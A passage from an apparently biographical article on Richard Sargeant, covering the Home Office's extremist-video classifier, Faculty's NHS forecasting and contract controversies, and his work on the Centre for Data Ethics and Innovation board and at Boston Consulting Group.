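On a site with ten Daesh videos per million, about five flags in six would be mistakes. If the site received five million uploads a day, it would wrongly flag 250 of them. Reviewers could manage that number, but a small site that blocked videos automatically would silence far more innocent users than propagandists. The word "accuracy" is also misleading here, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999 per cent accurate on the same site, missing only ten videos per million.

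The error rate came from randomly selected videos, most of which look nothing like propaganda. Mistakes are probably concentrated in footage that resembles it, such as news reports from Syria. If 1,000 of the million videos were of this kind and accounted for all 50 mistakes, the program would wrongly flag 5 per cent of them, a thousand times the published rate. Gibson said that the company had trained the model hard to avoid such mistakes but that he did not know how often they happened. YouTube's software had made a similar mistake the year before, when it removed research by Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, as extremist material.

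It was not entirely clear whether a person would check each flag. The Home Office wanted sites to build the program into the upload process, so that most propaganda never appeared online. The Conversation's *Online extremism UK government's Islamic State blocking tool is neat but incomplete* assumed that human moderators would make the final decision, and called this essential because a false label could lead to a ban or even an arrest. A site can satisfy both aims only by holding back a flagged video until someone has watched it. The article also criticised the government for not publishing the criteria it had used to label the training videos. The Home Office kept the details secret so that Daesh could not learn to evade the program, though *Wired* reported that the group could easily do so anyway.

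In November 2018 the digital minister still praised the program as an example of good work with AI in government, and hoped that the technology could also help against images of child abuse (*Margot James' speech at the Government Innovation Conference*). In April 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that no company had adopted the program, even though it was free. By then, it had done little to keep propaganda off the sites it was meant for.

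### Forecasting hospital admissions for the NHS

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Faculty helped the NHS predict hospital admissions and decide where to send equipment such as ventilators. Forecasts matter for such decisions because equipment takes time to move. For example, two hospitals might have 30 ventilators each. The first has 25 patients who need them and expects no change, while the second has 10 but expects 40 within a week. The first is closer to running out today, but the second is expected to be ten short within a week. If that forecast is wrong, moving ventilators from the first hospital to the second could leave the first without a reserve.

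The project raised questions about privacy. In April 2020 the *Guardian* reported that the government was using confidential patient data in its response to the virus. Faculty replied that the data was anonymous and that its work on the project gave it no access to health data. These claims are hard to reconcile unless Faculty meant that it had no access to individual patients' records. Daily totals for each hospital, which identify nobody, would still be useful for forecasting.

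Critics also objected to Warner attending a meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the experts who advised ministers on the pandemic, because a private contractor might influence policy there. He said that he went at the request of his client, the NHS, and would attend any meetings it found useful. Sargeant was an executive of the company at the time, but no source describes him as having a role in the NHS work.

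### Concerns about political links and contracts

The criticism of Faculty's pandemic work drew on an older controversy. Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit, paid the company £114,000 for its services in the 2016 referendum. In May 2017 the *Observer* reported that staff had moved between the company and Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy later at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' data, and that the two companies had hosted events together. Dominic Cummings, who had directed Vote Leave, paid Faculty another £260,000 through his private company in 2018 and 2019, then became Boris Johnson's chief adviser. Warner's brother, who had worked with Cummings on the campaign, was also a political adviser to the government and had access to SAGE meetings.

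Meanwhile, Faculty won public contracts worth at least £3 million between early 2018 and July 2020, according to the *Guardian*. Officials awarded it £400,000 of pandemic work without competition, saying they urgently needed more analysts. Urgency was a valid reason in the spring of 2020, but without rival bids nobody can tell whether another company would have done the work better or more cheaply.

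Two other cases involved people with a stake in the company. Lord Agnew, a Cabinet Office minister whose duties included promoting technology in public services, owned £90,000 of Faculty's shares. He handed control of them to a blind trust in September 2020 but kept the right to any profit. In the other case, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation hired Faculty while one of the company's executives, probably Sargeant, was on the centre's board, where he had served since November 2018. Faculty said the executive had taken no part in the decision.

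The company said that it followed government procurement rules and good practice on conflicts of interest, and that it had given up political work in 2019. The National Audit Office examined pandemic contracts and found that Agnew and other ministers had properly declared their interests. It found "no evidence of their involvement in procurement decisions or contract management". These findings substantially answer the suspicion that ministers steered contracts to the company, but they do not cover advisers or the advantage that a well-connected company may have when officials need help quickly and choose someone they already know.

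### The sale to Accenture

Despite the controversy, the Apax Digital Fund invested £30 million in Faculty in May 2021, bringing the company's total funding to £40 million. The investment was expected to create 400 jobs. Sargeant left for Boston Consulting Group that November.

In January 2026 the consulting firm Accenture agreed to buy Faculty. The companies did not disclose the exact terms, but the press reported a price of more than £740 million, or about $1 billion. Under the agreement, Warner was to become Accenture's chief technology officer while continuing to run Faculty. Sargeant had by then spent four years at Boston Consulting Group, one of Accenture's competitors.

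## Advising on data ethics and AI from 2018

Sargeant was an executive at Faculty, which sold AI to government, when he began advising ministers on AI ethics. The Digital Secretary, Jeremy Wright, appointed him to the first board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) for two years from 26 November 2018.

The UK Government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics* set out CDEI's tasks, which were to look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, agree good practice, and advise ministers where they needed new policy or regulation. CDEI could not fine a company, ban a product or write binding rules. Those powers stayed with Parliament, ministers and regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

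The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) chose the board through an open competition in summer 2018. Roger Taylor, founder of the healthcare data company Dr Foster, chaired it. The eleven other members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the fertility expert Robert Winston, Bishop of Oxford Steven Croft, and Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom. Three members then worked for data or software companies: Sargeant, Edwina Dunn of StarCount and Kriti Sharma of Sage.

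Ministers kept a good deal of control over the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which agreed its first two projects with government and needed the Secretary of State's approval for its work programme. A draft agreement with DCMS gave government six months to respond to recommendations. Board members thought this too long and asked for three, according to CDEI's minutes for January 2019.

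The board's rules make it hard to tell what any one member thought. According to the minutes of its first meeting, in December 2018, the board set its quorum at two thirds and agreed to decide by a simple majority of the quorum, so five votes could be enough on a board of twelve. All members were then expected to support the decision, and anyone planning to express a different view in public had to warn the chair or the secretariat first. The two reviews that CDEI began that winter therefore present its own findings and do not show that Sargeant agreed with every line.

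### The review of online targeting

Online targeting means using data about people to decide what each of them sees online, such as which video a site plays next or which advert appears beside it. CDEI wanted to know how this shaped people's experiences and what benefits and harms it brought. Four board members steered the review, and Sargeant was not one of them. The full board insisted on keeping political campaigning within the review's scope.

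CDEI commissioned a survey of existing research and then worked with the polling company Ipsos MORI to hold discussion events with the public. Some events were for young people, people in financial difficulty and people with mental health problems. The minutes for September 2019 record early results that most groups understood little about targeting, including people otherwise comfortable with technology. Participants liked personalised services but worried about vulnerable users.

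That worry is hard to act on because the participants were concerned about both privacy and protection, and protecting people can mean learning more about them. For example, a platform must work out that someone has a gambling problem before it can stop showing them betting adverts.

The final report, published in February 2020, recommended that the online harms regulator ministers were already planning should also oversee targeting. It also recommended requiring platforms to assess and explain the effects of their systems, give independent researchers secure access to data, and keep public archives of political and some other adverts. The Online Safety Act 2023 later made Ofcom the regulator and required platforms to consider their algorithms when assessing the risk from illegal content. It is uncertain how much CDEI influenced these provisions, since ministers had proposed the regulator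 in 2019, before CDEI finished its review.

### The review of bias in algorithmic decisions

Sargeant was much more involved in the second review. He and Sharma formed its steering group, with Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, as a secondary member. The group planned to meet every six weeks from February 2019.

The review covered decisions about people in which a computer program supplies a score or a recommendation. CDEI wanted to find out where bias could enter such decisions, and to give organisations a clear process for detecting and reducing it. It looked in turn at financial services, local government, recruitment, and crime and justice. It used research by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, to draft a framework for the ethical use of data analytics in policing. Board members also suggested examining how banks and public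 bodies buy these systems from technology companies.

In March 2020, at a meeting Sargeant missed, the board discussed the draft findings and observed that fairness "is not a universal concept", according to the minutes. For example, suppose a bank's program screens 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second would repay. A program that made no mistakes would approve exactly those 70. It would treat everyone who would repay in the same way, but it would approve 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. To approve 35 per cent of each group with the same number of loans, the bank would have to refuse 15 people who would have repaid and lend to 15 who would not.

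Even with better software, someone has to choose between these standards. The difference between the groups may itself come from past discrimination, for example in wages, which an accurate program would carry forward. In September 2020, according to its minutes, the board asked for the report to make clear that an unbiased system is not automatically fair or ethical.

The board had postponed publication because of the pandemic, and the report appeared on 27 November 2020. Its main recommendation was a mandatory transparency duty that would require public bodies to publish information about any algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals.

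Government adopted the idea but did not make it compulsory at first. CDEI and the Cabinet Office developed a standard form on which public bodies could record the algorithmic tools they used and why. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), public bodies were still piloting the form in March 2023, and board members were recommending that government use its purchasing rules to encourage more public bodies to take part. In February 2024 ministers announced that central departments would have to use it.

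### Faculty's contract and the register of interests

CDEI also wanted a technical comparison of methods for finding and reducing bias, and gave the work to Faculty after a competitive procurement in 2019. The complaint about a Faculty executive on CDEI's board arose from this contract. The executive was almost certainly Sargeant, the only board member who worked at Faculty.

The work fell within the subject of the review he was helping to steer. Steering groups had no formal say over spending, as the March 2019 minutes show, but the full board approved particular items. The only account of how CDEI handled his position is Faculty's statement that its executive took no part in the decision.

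On 30 April 2020 three Faculty representatives updated the board on their progress. Sargeant attended the meeting, and the minutes recorded "no declared interests" (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2020). This may mean only that nobody had anything new to declare, because the government had named his employer when it appointed him, and later minutes use the phrase "no new interests". But the April minutes do not record his connection with Faculty or whether he stayed for the presentation.

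CDEI had dealt with a similar case more openly in January 2019, when another member, Kate Rock, declared that she advised Instinctif Partners, which had a contract to run a communications workshop for CDEI. The minutes added that she had not been part of the procurement, and a similar statement in April 2020 would have settled the matter.

A register of interests is meant to deal with the more lasting conflicts of interest. Members list their jobs, shareholdings, public appointments and political activity, so that colleagues and the public can judge when someone should stand aside. In the last version of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *CDEI Advisory Board* register, from November 2022, Jack Clark declared that he was a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and owned shares in it. Jessica Lennard declared her job at Visa.

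CDEI first published the register on 1 May 2020, the day after the Faculty presentation and 17 months after the board's appointment, according to the publication history. Sargeant was then a member and should have had an entry. No copy of an entry for him has been found, and the November 2022 version omits him. The University of Exeter's *Council Minutes* (2019) list him as an independent member of the university's governing body, the kind of outside post that other CDEI board members listed in the register.

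Disclosure has limits in a case like Sargeant's because a company that builds AI for clients has a stake in what an official review recommends about AI, whether or not it wins a contract from the reviewers. He could leave the room when the board discussed Faculty, but he could hardly leave whenever it discussed the rules for Faculty's industry, since that was its purpose. DCMS accepted this limitation when it appointed people from business for their knowledge of it.

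### The board from 2021 to its closure

The first board's terms were due to end in November 2020 but continued past that date. In January 2021, members heard that their terms would end in May, while DCMS designed the process for choosing a new board.

By then the board had spent about two years discussing CDEI's independence. It wanted a "statutory footing", meaning that an Act of Parliament would set out CDEI's powers and duties, and ministers could not close it or change its purpose without going back to Parliament. In July 2019 members wanted this soon because they thought the problems were urgent (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2019). A DCMS official asked them for a detailed proposal first. In January 2021 some members were still arguing that a statutory body, perhaps answerable to Parliament, would be more permanent and have more authority (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation,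 2021). A survey of outside organisations had found that people valued CDEI's work but were unsure of its status.

Ministers took the opposite course in September 2021. In a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government said that CDEI's status as an expert committee was "adequate" and that it need not report to Parliament separately from DCMS. Its main job would now be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice. The change gave CDEI more practical work with departments and companies, but left it in a weaker position to tell ministers that their policy was wrong.

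The government announced a new advisory board at the same time. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021) lists "Richard Sergeant" as a technical specialist, alongside Clark. The surname is misspelled; the October 2021 minutes give it correctly and show both men at the first meeting. Dunn, Rock and Weller also stayed on from the first board, with Dunn as interim chair.

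The new board spent much of its time on AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and giving buyers and the public reason to trust the results. At the October 2022 meeting, members suggested that some organisations might adopt such checks because of regulation and others because of competition. They also proposed learning from nuclear power and cyber security, where assurance is already routine. Members made these points in small groups, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2022) did not record who made each one.

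That is the last meeting Sargeant is known to have attended. He, Dunn, Rock and Weller neither attended the next meeting, in March 2023, nor sent apologies. The same four are the only members missing from the register of November 2022, although Dunn was still finishing her term when she wrote *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* (2023) in January. Most likely, all the remaining members from 2018 left at about the same time, some four years after their appointment, but no announcement gives a date for Sargeant's departure.

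The date on one list of members, 25 April 2022, is unreliable, so the list is weak evidence that Sargeant left earlier. He attended meetings on 26 April and in July. The list also describes Neil Lawrence as interim chair, a role he took over from Dunn in 2023, so someone must have edited the text after April 2022.

The board met for the last time on 5 September 2023 and closed four days later. Croft, who had sat on the first board, asked about its status in the House of Lords. Viscount Camrose replied that the members had served fixed terms ending that month, and that CDEI would draw on a wider pool of expertise in its new parent department, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023). Marion Oswald, a legal academic and one of the departing members, spoke of the board's "disbanding" in Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's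 *Championing responsible innovation* (2023). She praised CDEI as an expert and constructive critic inside government and hoped it would keep a distinct identity.

### Boston Consulting Group

Sargeant moved to Boston Consulting Group in November 2021, a few weeks after the new board's first meeting, so he was a management consultant for most of his second term.

According to Boston Consulting Group's profile, Sargeant helps organisations in the public sector, energy and other industries reorganise around AI. The profile also lists him as global leader for City Flow by BCG X, the firm's technology arm, and a core member of its City Mobility Solutions hub in London. These titles suggest work on urban transport, but the profile names no client, city or project.

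The undated profile still lists him as a member of CDEI's board, which he had apparently left by March 2023, so it is weak evidence of what he does now. No later source confirms that he still holds these posts.

### Public statements on AI

Sargeant has said much less publicly about AI than about performance data. His 2013 post on New York's analysts is the earliest relevant piece, though it is more about data than machine learning. The Centre for Public Impact article *Data detectives*, which is probably his, makes a practical case for AI in government, arguing that people with scientific training can solve problems that officials have been working through by hand.

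The O'Reilly page for a 2019 AI conference has a biography describing him as helping senior leaders use AI effectively, but no text of a talk. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019) lists Taylor as the only witness when MPs examined CDEI's plans in February 2019, so Sargeant did not give evidence at that session.

In *The Smart State*, a report for the think tank Policy Exchange, Dupont (2018) thanked Sargeant and two colleagues for expert advice. The report argued for a Cabinet Office innovation lab devoted to AI, and for "privacy by default" principles that CDEI would help to write. Policy Exchange took responsibility for the views in the report, so the proposals cannot be attributed to Sargeant.

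CDEI's minutes rarely attribute remarks to individual members. One exception is from January 2019, when Sargeant and Sharma congratulated the staff on their progress with the bias review. In September 2020 the board agreed to write the review's preface collectively, so Sargeant shares responsibility for it with the other members, but nothing identifies his contribution.

Sargeant's Boston Consulting Group profile comes closest to a general argument. It describes him as passionate about changing technology, "human systems" and culture together, and says this is necessary to improve an organisation's performance by a large amount. On this view, a company that buys good software but keeps its old habits will gain little. The profile gives no evidence for the claim, and BCG has a commercial interest in it because the firm sells advice on reorganisation.

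No public statement by Sargeant about humans losing control of AI, or about catastrophic risks from it, has come to light.
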